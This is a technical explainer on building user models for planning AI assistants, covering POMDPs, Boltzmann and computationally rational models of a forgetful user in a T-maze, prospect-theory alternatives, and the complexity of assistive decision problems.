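# Modelling a human partner as a computationally rational agent in an AI assistant's planning problem

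## Why an assistant that plans needs a model of its user

An AI assistant that plans ahead chooses each action by estimating its consequences. When the assistant works with a person, many of those consequences are the person's own behaviour, so it needs a user model, which is a formal description of how the person perceives, remembers, decides and acts. A user model can be based on computational rationality, the theory that people behave as well as they can given their goals, their surroundings and the limits of their minds and bodies. On this view, an action that looks foolish is often a sensible choice by someone who has forgotten something.

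Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, give the example of someone looking for a mislaid phone in several places where it is very unlikely to be. The owner has lost track of where they last had it, and each place is a reasonable guess given what they still remember. Suppose an assistant in the house detected the phone going into a coat pocket. It could stay silent, remind the owner that they were holding the phone when they hung up the coat, or tell them to look in the coat. Speaking interrupts the owner, and is unnecessary if they were about to check the coat anyway. If the assistant stays silent, they may spend another ten minutes opening drawers. The best option depends on what the owner would do next in each case.

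### The search as a decision problem

The usual mathematical form for a series of choices is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces* (Gori, Nioche and colleagues, 2026) describes an MDP as having four parts. The set of states $S$ contains complete descriptions of the situation, including where the phone is and which room the person is in. The set of actions $A$ includes walking to the hall and searching a drawer. The transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The reward function $R(s, a, s')$ assigns a number to that step, perhaps −1 for each place searched and +10 for finding the phone. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probability of the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier history.

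A policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The average total reward that a policy collects is its return,

$$E_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number no greater than 1, makes later rewards count for less. Solving the MDP means finding the policy with the highest return. The sum over future steps is what makes this planning. In older mixed-initiative systems, where software and user share control of a task, the software compared only the immediate costs and benefits of stepping in, as Gori and colleagues point out. An assistant that maximises return can accept a small cost now, for instance by asking a question, because the answer will pay off several steps later.

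The person hunting for the phone cannot see the whole state, since the phone's location is exactly what they lack. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, covers this case. It adds a set of possible observations $\Omega$ and an observation function $O(o \mid s', a)$, the probability of observing $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$. The decision-maker now works from a belief $b$, a probability distribution over the states it might be in, and revises the belief by Bayes' rule after each action and observation:

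$$b'(s') \propto O(o \mid s', a) \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s).$$

The sum uses the old belief and the action to predict the next state, and the factor in front of it gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely. A POMDP policy takes the belief as its input, $\pi(a \mid b)$, because the latest observation alone is rarely enough to determine what to do.

For example, the owner might give the kitchen a probability of 0.6, the coat 0.3 and the car 0.1. They search the kitchen and find nothing, but they know that they overlook things about one time in ten. The kitchen's weight falls to 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 while the others stay at 0.3 and 0.1, and dividing by the total of 0.46 gives 0.13, 0.65 and 0.22. The coat is now the best place to search. But if the owner forgets having searched the kitchen, their belief returns to the original probabilities and they search the kitchen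 again. This looks pointless to an onlooker who remembers the first search, although it is the right choice given the owner's mistaken belief. Zhu and colleagues build their user model on this mechanism, with the rate of forgetting as a cognitive bound, a parameter $\theta$ that varies from user to user.

### What the assistant has to predict

The assistant also faces a POMDP, but different information is hidden from it. In Zhu and colleagues' version, the assistant observes the user's actions and the whole environment, including what the user is looking for. It cannot observe the user's $\theta$ or their cognitive state, meaning what they still remember. The assistant can do nothing without penalty, or it can incur a penalty to give one of two kinds of hint. A memory hint reminds the user of an earlier observation, and an action hint suggests the next move.

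Let finding the phone at the next attempt be worth 1 and let speaking cost 0.2 (again, invented figures). Then speaking beats silence by

$$P(\text{found} \mid \text{hint}) - P(\text{found} \mid \text{silence}) - 0.2.$$

Both probabilities depend on the user, so the value of a hint can change even when the phone and the coat stay where they are. If the user would have tried the coat anyway nine times in ten, even a hint that never fails gains only 0.1, and the assistant should keep quiet. If the user would try the coat one time in ten without a hint and eight times in ten with one, speaking is worth 0.5. If the user distrusts the assistant, so that a hint raises their chance of trying the coat only from 0.1 to 0.2, speaking loses 0.1.

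In an MDP, the assistant's transition function has to include the user's reaction to the assistant's actions. The assistant could in principle learn these transition probabilities by trial and error, without representing the user as a decision-maker. Gori and colleagues grant this but name two difficulties. The user's policy may change, which would make the learned probabilities out of date. Good results may also be due to the user, who has perhaps learned to anticipate the assistant's poor choices and hedge against them. An assistant with a user model can also anticipate mistakes it has not yet seen anyone make, for example because it can tell that the user lacks some information.

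Howes, Jokinen and Oulasvirta (2023) argue in *Towards machines that understand people* that a cooperative agent must predict how people adapt their behaviour to its actions, so knowing the user's present state is not enough. For example, an assistant might remind two people about a coat when both believe that the phone is in the kitchen. One remembers the reminder as far as the hall, while the other forgets it on the way and wanders back to the kitchen. Even a perfect record of what each had in mind before the reminder would not let the assistant predict this difference, because it depends on what their memories do over the next minute.

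A planning assistant needs rules for how its help changes the user. In Zhu and colleagues' model, the user always trusts a memory hint and puts the forgotten observation back into memory, where it can decay again. An action hint leaves memory unchanged, and the user follows it only when unsure what to do, meaning that the entropy of the user's policy (how evenly it spreads probability over the actions) is above a fixed threshold. The paper justifies both rules by intuition about how people take advice, and all its results come from simulated users who obey them. A real person who has had two bad reminders from the assistant may well ignore the next one.

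### From economic man to the forgetful user

The idea that a theory of choice should account for the chooser's limits goes back to Herbert Simon. In 1955, in a passage reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he set out to replace the "global rationality of economic man" with a kind of rationality that fits the information and computing capacity organisms actually have. The term "bounded rationality" now covers a wide range of accounts that depart from perfect rationality, many of which have little to do with maximising.

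Research on assistants first addressed planning, using a fairly simple model of the user. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, copyright 2006) models assistance as a POMDP in which the user's goal is hidden, and a 2014 journal article of the same title extends the work. The assistant observes the world and the user's actions, and its belief is a distribution over goals $g$. When the user takes action $a$ in state $s$, the assistant multiplies the probability of each goal by $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, the probability that a user with that goal would take that action, and rescales. For example, if the user takes a few steps towards some gold, the gold becomes a more likely goal. Each transition in the assistant's planning problem consists of its own action followed by the user's, which it predicts from the same $\pi$.

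The assistant starts out without knowing $\pi$, so Fern and colleagues assume that the user is close to rational. They compute $Q(a, s, g)$, the value of taking action $a$ and then pursuing the goal as well as possible without help, and set

$$\hat\pi(a \mid s, g) = \frac{\exp\big(K \, Q(a, s, g)\big)}{Z(s, g)},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Better actions get more probability, and the single number $K$ controls how sharply. This is Boltzmann rationality. It serves as a starting guess, which the assistant can correct as it watches a particular user. Planning stays hard even so: the authors prove that finding an optimal assistant policy is PSPACE-complete, a class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient general method. Their assistants therefore use a shortcut, scoring each action by its average value across the possible goals as if the true goal were about to come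 to light. The shortcut gives no credit to actions whose only use is to gather information.

Fern and colleagues tested the assistants with 12 computer science graduate students in a single session. In one game, the student crossed a grid of 49 squares to fetch a resource while the assistant opened doors. The students needed 55% fewer actions than the best possible unassisted route would have taken. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78%. With the user model frozen at the Boltzmann starting guess, the saving was still 51%. In a cooking game, the two versions tested, both with the frozen model, saved 64% and 54%. A further test used a log of 810 real requests to open or save files, but with a simulated user who took any suggestion that shortened the path and otherwise navigated optimally. The average number of clicks fell from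 1.37 to 1.23, a gain that depends on users being nearly as rational as the model assumes.

The rough user model did well here, probably because the tasks were easy. Fern and colleagues say that performing optimally in tasks like moving through folders is not difficult for humans. Their model is less suited to the phone example, because $\pi$ depends only on the visible state of the world and the goal and so can't represent what the user has forgotten. If the user returned to the kitchen, an assistant built this way could treat the visit as noise or conclude that the user wants something there, but neither conclusion would lead it to mention the coat. Fern and colleagues note that richer user models would fit into the same framework.

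Computational rationality supplies a richer model of the user. Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014), in *Computational Rationality*, took its central idea from artificial intelligence. In 1995, Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian had defined a bounded optimal agent as one that runs the best program its machinery can run, by some measure of performance, in the environments of interest. Lewis and colleagues applied this idea to psychology. The theorist specifies a machine with limits (noisy perception, a leaky memory, slow processing), an environment and a utility function, then calculates which program would do best on that machine and predicts that people will behave as that program does. The approach does not require that people do this calculation in their heads. They chose a new name because "bounded rationality" had come to suggest a rejection of optimality, and they wanted to keep optimality.

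A year later, Gershman, Horvitz and Tenenbaum (2015) used the same phrase more broadly in *Computational rationality*, a review in *Science*. They argued that artificial intelligence, cognitive science and neuroscience were converging again on a shared computational view of intelligence, and described the goal as finding the decisions with the highest expected utility while taking into account the time and other resources that computation uses. Lewis and colleagues treat the limits mostly as a fixed property of the machine, whereas in this review a rational agent also has to decide how much to compute.

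### What to ask of a user model

The predictions of a user model of this kind are seldom obvious from its description. The model may assume that the user forgets at rate $\theta$, but we can predict that the user will go back to the kitchen, or stop searching and guess, only after calculating the best policy for someone who forgets at that rate.

Howes, Lewis and Singh (2014) explain that computational rationality assumes optimality and does not test it. When a prediction fails, the researcher revises the account of the person's limits and tries again. This is a reasonable way to find those limits, but a close fit reached after several revisions is weaker evidence of accuracy than a correct prediction made in advance, which is what an assistant needs.

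A user model can be accurate about everything it contains and still be unable to represent something the user does. Fern and colleagues, for instance, assume that the user is oblivious to the assistant, so their model cannot represent someone who acts in order to be understood. The model in their 2006 paper also allowed only one goal per episode. People had changed their minds halfway through earlier informal trials, so Fern and colleagues gave each participant a goal instead of letting them choose.

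## What a computationally rational user model is

A computationally rational user model consists of an environment, a set of cognitive bounds and a utility function, which scores how well an episode went for the user. The user's policy is calculated from these three. *Computational Rationality as a Theory of Interaction* (Oulasvirta, Jokinen and Howes, 2022) applies this approach to people using computers.

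### The definition

Lewis and colleagues give the exact form. They treat the person as an information-processing machine $M$ that can run some programs and not others. Each program amounts to a policy, so the machine comes with a set $\Pi_M$ of policies that it can carry out. Let $h$ be a history, meaning the sequence of observations and actions in one episode, and let $U(h)$ be its utility. The predicted policy is then

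$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi_M} \; E_{E \sim p(E)} \; E_{h \sim (\pi, E)}\big[U(h)\big].$$

The inner average is over the histories that $\pi$ could produce in an environment $E$, and the outer average is over the environments to which the person has adapted.

The model represents the user's cognitive bounds by restricting the policy set $\Pi_M$. A fully rational agent can choose any computable policy, including one that responds to every detail of the past. A forgetful user has fewer policies to choose from, because two different pasts that leave the same traces in memory must lead to the same action probabilities.

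The distribution $p(E)$ matters because people bring habits from earlier environments. Someone who kept the cutlery in the left-hand drawer for ten years will probably look there in a new kitchen. An assistant that knows only the new kitchen would treat this as a mistake, although the habit is optimal for the old one.

People need not do this calculation in their heads. Practice, instruction, culture or evolution may bring them to the policy instead, and the formula gives the policy that these processes reach if they go as far as the bounds allow. It therefore describes practised behaviour better than it describes first attempts. In one of their examples, Lewis and colleagues assume that the participants had adapted over thousands of trials.

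The maximisation compares policies only by their utility, so it selects the one with the highest utility even if another fits the recorded behaviour better. The modeller may still use the records to estimate a bound, such as the rate of forgetting, or to check the prediction afterwards.

*A Workflow for Building Computationally Rational Models of Human Behavior* (Chandramouli, Shi and colleagues, 2024) sets up the user's problem as a POMDP. Modellers now usually solve it by reinforcement learning, in which a simulated user tries out actions over many episodes and comes to favour those that brought reward. The course *Introduction to Cognitive Modeling* teaches modellers to define the task, the internal processes and the goals first, then train the agent and inspect what it does. Lewis's page at the University of Michigan also describes reinforcement learning as the method behind his group's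 most recent models. However, training can stop short of the best policy, and the simulated user then makes mistakes that come from the training and not from any human limit. Someone who sees only the behaviour may find it hard to tell which mistakes are which.

### A user who forgets

The forgetful user of Zhu and colleagues is a worked case of this definition. The user's memory holds a record of everything they have observed and done, and the record decays. Write $\tilde h_t$ for its content at time $t$, which is the user's cognitive state. It changes at each step according to

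$$\tilde h_t \sim f_\theta(\tilde h_{t-1}, o_t, a_{t-1}).$$

The function $f_\theta$ takes the old memory, the newest observation $o_t$ and the last action $a_{t-1}$, and returns a probability distribution over what the user remembers now. It can alter old entries as well as new ones, so the user may now misremember an observation they remembered correctly a minute ago. It can represent false memories as well as lost ones.

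The user then works out what to believe, taking the remembered observations $\tilde o$ and actions $\tilde a$ at face value:

$$\tilde b_t(s_t) \propto \sum_{s_0, \dots, s_{t-1}} p(s_0)\, O(\tilde o_0 \mid s_0) \prod_{i=1}^{t} O(\tilde o_i \mid s_i)\, T(s_i \mid s_{i-1}, \tilde a_{i-1}).$$

The sum covers every sequence of states that could have led to the present one, and weights each sequence by how well it fits the memory. An agent with perfect memory can avoid this long calculation by updating its previous belief with the latest observation and discarding the rest. The forgetful user needs the full calculation because a change to an old memory changes what the user should have believed ever since.

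Finally, the user chooses an action by a softmax rule, which has the same form as Fern and colleagues' Boltzmann formula, with $\tau$ in place of $K$:

$$\pi(a \mid \tilde b; \theta) \propto \exp\big(\tau\, Q^*(\tilde b, a; \theta)\big).$$

Here $Q^*(\tilde b, a; \theta)$ is the return the user can expect after action $a$ if they keep forgetting at rate $\theta$. The bound therefore corrupts the belief on which the user acts and also changes which plans are worth making, so a user with a poor memory plans around it.

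Zhu and colleagues are inconsistent about $\tau$. With the formula, they call it an inverse temperature, so a higher value makes the user more reliable. If one action is worth 0.8 and the only alternative 0.5, the user picks the better action 71% of the time at $\tau = 3$ and 95% of the time at $\tau = 10$. In the appendix, they say a high $\tau$ produces more random actions, which would be correct if the rule divided $Q^*$ by $\tau$. The same user would then pick the better action 52% of the time at $\tau = 3$ and 51% at $\tau = 10$. The formula above keeps the inverse-temperature reading, but their simulation values fit the appendix's reading, since they describe the runs at $\tau = 10$ as the noisiest.

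### The forgetful user in a maze

Zhu and colleagues put this user in a T-maze, a classic test of working memory, which they simulated as a grid. The user starts in a hallway. A room below the hallway contains an object such as a ball, and the two arms at the top of the maze each end at an object, one of which matches. The user sees only the three-by-three block of squares around them, so they have to look at the object in the room, remember it, and walk to the matching arm. Reaching the correct arm earns

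$$1 - 0.9 \times \frac{\text{steps taken}}{\text{maximum steps}},$$

and anything else earns nothing.

At every step, each record of the object in the user's memory has probability $\theta$, the forgetting rate, of turning into a default value, so a record survives $k$ steps with probability $(1-\theta)^k$. The probability of surviving three steps is 0.22 at a forgetting rate of 0.4 and 0.03 at a rate of 0.7. Each look at the object leaves a separate record, and the user remembers the object if at least one record survives. At a rate of 0.4, a user who looked only three steps ago remembers with probability 0.22, and a user who looked both three and four steps ago remembers with probability 0.32.

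Zhu and colleagues trained eleven policies, one for each forgetting rate from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, using proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. With perfect memory, the user takes one step down, sees the object and goes directly to the correct arm. At a rate of 0.4, the user first takes extra looks. At 0.7, the user forgets the object before reaching the turn and goes back down to check it. At a rate of 1, the user doesn't visit the room and turns left or right at random.

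The behaviour at a rate of 1 follows from the reward. Suppose, with invented distances, that the maximum is 20 steps, the direct walk to an arm takes 4 and a visit to the room adds 2. A random guess without the visit earns 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41 on average. A visit lowers the reward for a correct choice to 0.73, so a user who forgets immediately and has to guess averages about 0.37. If $m$ is the chance of still remembering the object at the junction, a visit earns more on average than guessing without one when 0.73 × (1 + $m$)/2 exceeds 0.41, or when $m$ is above about 0.12. This calculation leaves out the option of turning back after forgetting, which makes a visit more attractive to a user with a poor memory because a lapse then adds steps but may not lose them the whole reward.

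The extra looks and the return trip emerged from training when the forgetting rate changed, as expected under the theory, without anyone programming them. The evidence is still limited. Zhu and colleagues show one representative path for each rate and don't report how often each pattern occurred. They judged the behaviour plausible by eye, without having people walk the maze for comparison. They also write that this memory model is probably too simple for realistic agents.

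The model simplifies forgetting by making the maze user's memories fade at a constant rate, regardless of their age or how likely the user is to need them. Lewis and colleagues cite a 1991 argument by John Anderson and Lael Schooler that forgetting is adapted to the world, where the chance of needing a piece of information declines as a power of its age. A power law falls more slowly in the long run than $(1-\theta)^k$, so a user who forgot this way would keep some old memories for much longer.

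### Who goes back to look again?

Other kinds of user model also allow for people who aren't perfectly rational. The return trip is a good way to compare them. In it, the user sees the ball, walks most of the way to the junction, then goes back down to look again.

A fully rational user never does this. An agent with perfect memory becomes certain about the ball when it first sees it and stays certain, so a second look takes extra steps and adds no information. The forgetful user goes from certainty back to even odds when the last record disappears, although nothing in the maze has changed.

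Boltzmann rationality applied to the true situation makes the return possible, but only as an error. With the distances above, a step back wastes two moves, so it is worth 0.09 less than a step forward. At an inverse temperature of 30, with only forward and back available, the user steps back about 6% of the time. Three such steps in a row have a probability of about 0.00025, and after each one the user is again most likely to turn towards the correct arm. A modeller could lower the inverse temperature until the return became likely, but the predicted user would then make errors everywhere, including where real users go straight ahead. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) identify the same limit in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*: the closest this model can get to a consistently suboptimal person is to give every action equal probability.

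Zhu and colleagues also use a softmax rule, so their model differs from a Boltzmann-rational one in the belief to which the rule applies. At a forgetting rate of zero, their user is a Boltzmann-rational agent with a correct belief. At higher rates, the model makes going back likely once the user has forgotten and unlikely while they remember. This distinction is useful to an assistant because a reminder helps only if the user has forgotten.

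A modeller could instead list known biases and include a tendency to check things twice. The list would account for the return trip, but it would also predict one for a user who remembers the ball perfectly well. The modeller would need further rules for when checking starts, how it varies with memory and whether a reminder stops it. In the forgetful user model, a single parameter determines all three, provided that forgetting is the cause of the checking. If someone checks again because they are anxious, the list will predict their behaviour better.

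Kwon and colleagues use cumulative prospect theory, a risk-aware model from behavioural economics. It distorts rewards and probabilities before the softmax rule applies. Gains count as $R^\alpha$ and losses as $-\lambda(-R)^\beta$. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ between 0 and 1, differences between large amounts shrink, and a $\lambda$ above 1 makes losses weigh more than gains. A second function can inflate small probabilities and deflate large ones.

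In one of their tasks, a person and a robot arm stack cups into one of two towers. The stable tower always earns 20 points, while the unstable one earns 105 but collapses 80% of the time, for an average of 21. Because the unstable tower has the higher average, a Boltzmann model must give it a probability of at least one half, whatever the noise level. Yet most of the 50 online participants chose the stable tower, and the ten participants in a later laboratory study built it in 75% of trials. The risk-aware model can account for this. If gains count as their square roots, for example, the unstable tower is worth 0.2 × 10.2, or about 2, and the stable one about 4.5. The ten laboratory participants also finished faster when the robot planned with the risk-aware model than with the Boltzmann model.

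But the risk-aware model doesn't predict the return trip. If the modeller gives it the probabilities that follow from everything the user has seen, the correct arm has a probability of 1. The distortion leaves probabilities of 0 and 1 unchanged, so the user has no risk to avoid by checking. Kwon and colleagues designed the model for other situations. Their studies with people all used single choices, though they also simulated longer sequences in a grid world.

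An imitative model instead learns which action people took in each recorded situation and reproduces it. Gori and colleagues describe some assistants that learn a user policy from earlier demonstrations in this way, and others that use a parametric model that the designer tunes. An imitative model would predict the return trip if its records contained enough forgetful people in similar mazes. With plentiful records, it might well be more accurate than Zhu and colleagues' model. Its predictions are less reliable when the assistant does something new. If nobody in the records received a reminder at the junction, the imitative model has no example of what people do next, whereas the forgetful user model can recalculate the policy with the memory restored, provided the user accepts the reminder.

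The return trip is an easy case for a model of memory, but other cases are harder. In another study by Kwon and colleagues, 30 people imagined driving towards a yellow traffic light. Running a red light meant a $500 ticket, and stopping meant a fine for returning a rental car late. When the light had only a 5% chance of turning red, accelerating was the better choice on average, but most people still chose to stop. Forgetting doesn't explain this, because in one version of the question the participants had the exact probability in front of them.

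A modeller can explain why the driver stops at the yellow light by changing the utility function. Lewis and colleagues allow a utility function to include sensitivity to risk, and stopping is rational for a driver who hates tickets enough. But if a modeller may repair any failed prediction this way, it isn't clear what would count as a failure of the model.

### Can the theory fail?

Mathematically, the objection is that any fixed rule of behaviour, however foolish, is optimal under a utility function that gives 1 to histories in which the person follows the rule and 0 to all others. Cognitive bounds can also make any rule optimal, because if $\Pi_M$ contains only one policy, that policy is the best available. Someone who puts their phone in the freezer every night can thus be modelled as maximising a utility function that rewards doing so, or as having a mind that can do nothing else, but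 neither explanation adds anything to what we had already observed.

Proponents accept part of this. Lewis and colleagues write that their framework, like any framework, "cannot be falsified; it can only be more or less useful." *Utility Maximization and Bounds on Human Information Processing* (Howes, Lewis and Singh, 2014) reports a related complaint by the psychologists Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis, who considered the prior beliefs and utility functions in Bayesian models of the mind arbitrary. Howes and colleagues set that debate aside and treat optimality as a tool for working out what a theory of human limits implies.

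The tool can still produce theories that fail. Once a modeller has fixed the utility, the environment and the bounds, the optimal policy follows, and people may not behave that way. Comparing the two is informative to the extent that the modeller had independent reasons for those choices, such as a payment scheme in an experiment or a reaction time from a different task. Lewis and colleagues add that if a model without the bounds matches the behaviour equally well, the match is no evidence for the bounds.

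Their three worked examples meet these standards to different degrees. In one, people were paid to make two responses in a set order. The payment scheme supplied the utility function, and in one experiment the modellers estimated how long each person's mental processes took from data other than those they wanted to explain. Psychologists had often taken the slowing that occurs when people do two tasks at once as a sign that the mind selects only one response at a time. But a simulated mind that could select several responses at once also slowed down when it behaved optimally, so the slowing alone doesn't show that the mind has this limit.

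Another example models eye movements as people decide whether a row of six letter strings contains a non-word. The utility again came from the payment scheme, which the experimenters varied, and the delays in the visual and motor systems came from earlier research. The modellers fitted only one bound, the amount of perceptual noise, to the behaviour. They also fitted the noise level separately for rival models that lacked some or all of the delays, and the model with no delays still fitted worst. Fitting one value weakens the test only slightly, and the comparison could have shown that the delays were unnecessary.

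The example on reasoning is much looser. In the Wason selection task, people see four cards showing A, K, 7 and 2, and choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 7 on the other. The correct choice is A and 2, but in the data Lewis and colleagues use, only 4% of people chose that pair, while 46% chose A and 7. Following an earlier analysis by Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater, Lewis and colleagues computed the best choice for two utility functions, gaining information and verifying the rule, in two environments, one where the properties in the rule were rare and one where they were common. A and 7 was the best choice in only one of the four combinations, where people seek information and are used to the properties being rare.

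Rarity is a reasonable assumption, since in their example most things are neither diseases nor symptoms. But the task asks people to test a rule, and the main evidence for a different utility function is that it explains their answers. Lewis and colleagues then suggest that the 4% may have had the verification utility, and that people who turned over only the A may have minded the effort of thinking. The objection has force if each group of answers can have its own utility function.

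Howes and colleagues use work by Philip Holmes and Jonathan Cohen to illustrate how bounds are revised after a failed prediction. Holmes and Cohen calculated the best performance for certain two-way choices and found that people did worse. They then proposed that people time their rewards inaccurately and incur a penalty for adjusting their strategy. A separate experiment can measure inaccurate timing, so the proposal can gain independent support.

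Modellers probably fix some of their inputs independently as a matter of routine, but seldom all of them. This judgement is based on a few examples, most of which proponents selected. The 2024 workflow by Chandramouli and colleagues, which draws on a decade of such modelling, supports it by including reward specification and parameter inference among the steps it calls "rife with pitfalls". Parameter inference would hardly be a standard step if modellers usually measured the bounds independently. Utility is probably harder to fix independently than the bounds. Laboratory payments can fix it, but nobody pays people to look for a phone at home, and Howes and colleagues list a theory of what organisms maximise among the field's main unresolved questions.

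Zhu and colleagues' model has hardly any independent support of this kind. They chose the form of forgetting for its simplicity and set its rate by hand in the simulations, while their assistant estimates the rate from the same user's behaviour. The model is still easy to refute, because so little in it can be adjusted. It implies that people who cannot retain the object will not bother to look at it, so it would be wrong if such people went down to the room anyway. A modeller could add a reward for curiosity to fit this behaviour, but the addition would be justified only if it also predicted something else, such as how long people look at objects that have no bearing on the task.

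## How the user becomes part of the assistant's environment

A user and an assistant who share a task are two decision-makers, and each has information that the other lacks. The general model for this is the partially observable stochastic game (POSG), which extends the POMDP to several agents. In each round, every agent receives its own observation and chooses from its own set of actions. The environment then moves to a new state that depends on the joint action, which is the combination of all the agents' choices, and each agent receives its own reward. If all agents always receive the same reward, the game is a decentralised POMDP (Dec-POMDP).

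Gori and colleagues adapt this game to people and software, who mostly take turns. In their version, the user observes the situation and updates their internal state, then acts, which changes the task. The assistant then does the same. This is still a POSG, because an agent can take an empty action on turns when it does nothing. Their version suits a forgetful user better than the textbook version because it represents the user's internal state separately and has a separate rule for how that state changes.

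The best assistance, on their definition, is the assistant policy that maximises the user's total reward:

$$\pi_A^* = \arg\max_{\pi_A} J_U(\pi_U, \pi_A).$$

Here $J_U$ is the user's expected return when the user follows $\pi_U$ and the assistant follows $\pi_A$. Evaluating the formula requires $\pi_U$, so the designer has to decide where the user's policy comes from.

### Fixing one of the two policies

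The game turns into a different problem depending on which policies the designer already has. Gori and colleagues distinguish four cases.

| | Assistant's policy known | Assistant's policy still to find |
|---|---|---|
| **User's policy known** | Simulation: run both and record the rewards | Assistant design: an MDP or POMDP for the assistant |
| **User's policy still to find** | User modelling: an MDP or POMDP for the user | Joint learning: the full game |

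When both policies are fixed, nothing is left to optimise, but a designer can run them together to see how an interface would perform. If only the assistant's policy is fixed, as with an autocorrect that never changes, the user has a single-agent problem, and its solution is a model of how people type with that autocorrect. If only the user's policy is fixed, the assistant has the single-agent problem. If neither policy is fixed, as when an interface adapts to people who are still learning to use it, the full game remains.

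Zhu and colleagues worked through two of these cases in turn. They first trained their eleven maze users with no assistant present, which is user modelling, then froze those users and trained an assistant to help them. The user's policy is known only up to a parameter, the forgetting rate. The assistant has the user's policy for every rate but isn't told which rate its user has, so the rate becomes a hidden part of the state.

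This step from two agents to one is exact as long as the user's policy is fixed. *AssistanceZero* (2025), a paper on training assistants that don't know what their user wants, credits Rohin Shah and colleagues (2020) with the general result that finding the best response to a fixed human policy is equivalent to solving a single-agent POMDP. A fixed policy gives each user action a definite probability in each situation, so the planner can treat the action like any other chance event. In *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022) similarly reduce the problem of assisting a human with bounded rationality to a Bayes-adaptive POMDP, in which the model's unknown parameters are part of the hidden state.

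### Why designers avoid the full game

The main reason for fixing the user's policy is that the alternative is computationally harder. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) proves that planning for a Dec-POMDP with a finite number of steps is NEXP-complete when there are two or more agents. NEXP-complete problems are the hardest problems in NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Some problems in NEXP provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so the hardest have none either. Nobody has proved this for ordinary POMDPs. Dec-POMDPs are a special case of POSGs, so planning for POSGs is at least as hard.

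Suppose the assistant has three actions and receives one of two observations after each action. A deterministic policy specifies an action for every possible history of observations. Over three steps there are 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 histories and so $3^7$ = 2,187 policies, while over five steps there are 31 histories and about 6 × 10¹⁴ policies. If the user has just as many, there are about 4 × 10²⁹ pairs of policies. A POMDP also has an enormous number of policies, but the planner doesn't have to list them, because the agent's belief summarises everything in its past that matters for the future. In the game between the assistant and the user, each agent's best action also depends on what the other has privately seen and how it will act on that, and the other's policy is not yet fixed.

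Some special cases are easier. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, identify classes of shared-goal problems whose complexity ranges from NEXP down to P, including some in which neither agent's actions affect the other's part of the world. Assistance seldom fits that description, because the assistant is meant to affect how well the user does. Goldman and Zilberstein also found that adding communication didn't change the worst-case complexity of any class they considered. Letting an assistant ask questions may improve its help, but it doesn't make planning easy in general.

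Fern and colleagues show that planning is PSPACE-complete even with a fixed user. In *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, Fern and Tadepalli (2010) prove that this holds even if the world responds predictably to every action. Their proof moves the randomness of an arbitrary POMDP into the user's policy. This produces very odd users, whose actions reveal practically nothing about the goal until the end of the episode. Ordinary users may be much easier to plan for.

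Fern and Tadepalli therefore also consider an easier setting, in which the user can reach the goal alone, accepts help whenever it suits that goal and loses nothing by ignoring it. Exact planning is still PSPACE-complete in general, but a simple rule works well. The assistant always offers the action that suits the remaining goals with the greatest total prior probability. Each refusal eliminates at least half of the remaining probability. With eight equally likely goals, the user refuses at most three offers, however long the episode lasts.

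A forgetful user doesn't meet these conditions. If they forget what they saw and walk towards the wrong arm of a maze, an assistant that rules out goals in this way will discard their true goal.

### The assistant's transition function

The reduction puts the user inside the assistant's transition function. Let $x$ be the state of the task, $h$ the user's cognitive state and $\theta$ their cognitive bounds. The assistant takes action $a_A$. The user then perceives $o$, their cognitive state becomes $h'$, they take action $a_H$, and the task moves to $x'$. Multiplying the probabilities of these steps, and adding up all the observations and user actions that could lead to the same result, gives

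$$T_A(x', h' \mid x, h, \theta, a_A) = \sum_{o} \sum_{a_H} O(o \mid x)\; f_\theta(h' \mid h, o, a_A)\; \pi_H(a_H \mid h', a_A; \theta)\; P(x' \mid x, a_H, a_A),$$

while $\theta$ stays as it is. (The user's memory of their own last action also belongs in $f_\theta$, but the formula omits it for brevity.)

The first factor, $O(o \mid x)$, is the user's perception. In the T-maze, each task state allows only one observation.

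The second factor, $f_\theta(h' \mid h, o, a_A)$, is the user's memory, which is where a memory hint has its effect. In Zhu and colleagues' model, the user first forgets as usual, and then the hint overwrites one record with what the user really saw.

The third factor, $\pi_H(a_H \mid h', a_A; \theta)$, is the probability of the user's choice. It follows the softmax rule, except that a user who is unsure enough to accept an action hint takes the suggested action with probability 1.

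The fourth factor, $P(x' \mid x, a_H, a_A)$, describes how the task state changes. Zhu and colleagues assume that only the user's actions change it, so they can omit $a_A$. But $a_A$ is needed in a task like Fern and colleagues' grid game, where the assistant opens doors.

The sums in $T_A$ are needed because the assistant must choose an action before it knows what will happen. In Zhu and colleagues' version, the assistant receives the same observation as the user before it decides, so only the sum over $a_H$ is needed. A planner can treat $T_A$ like any other POMDP transition function, with $h$ and $\theta$ as hidden variables.

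### What the assistant observes and what it pays

Zhu and colleagues call the complete problem an assistive POMDP. Its state at time $t$ consists of the task state $x_t$, the user's previous cognitive state $h_{t-1}$ and the bounds $\theta$. The state includes the previous cognitive state, not the current one, because the current one still depends on the help the assistant is about to give.

Besides $x_t$, the assistant receives the user's current observation and the action the user has just taken, with probability

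$$O(o_t \mid x_t)\; \pi_H(a_{H,t-1} \mid h_{t-1}, a_{A,t-1}; \theta).$$

The second factor lets the assistant learn about $h$ and $\theta$ from the user's actions. If the user takes an action that is likely for someone who has forgotten and unlikely for someone who remembers, the assistant uses Bayes' rule to raise its probability that the user has forgotten.

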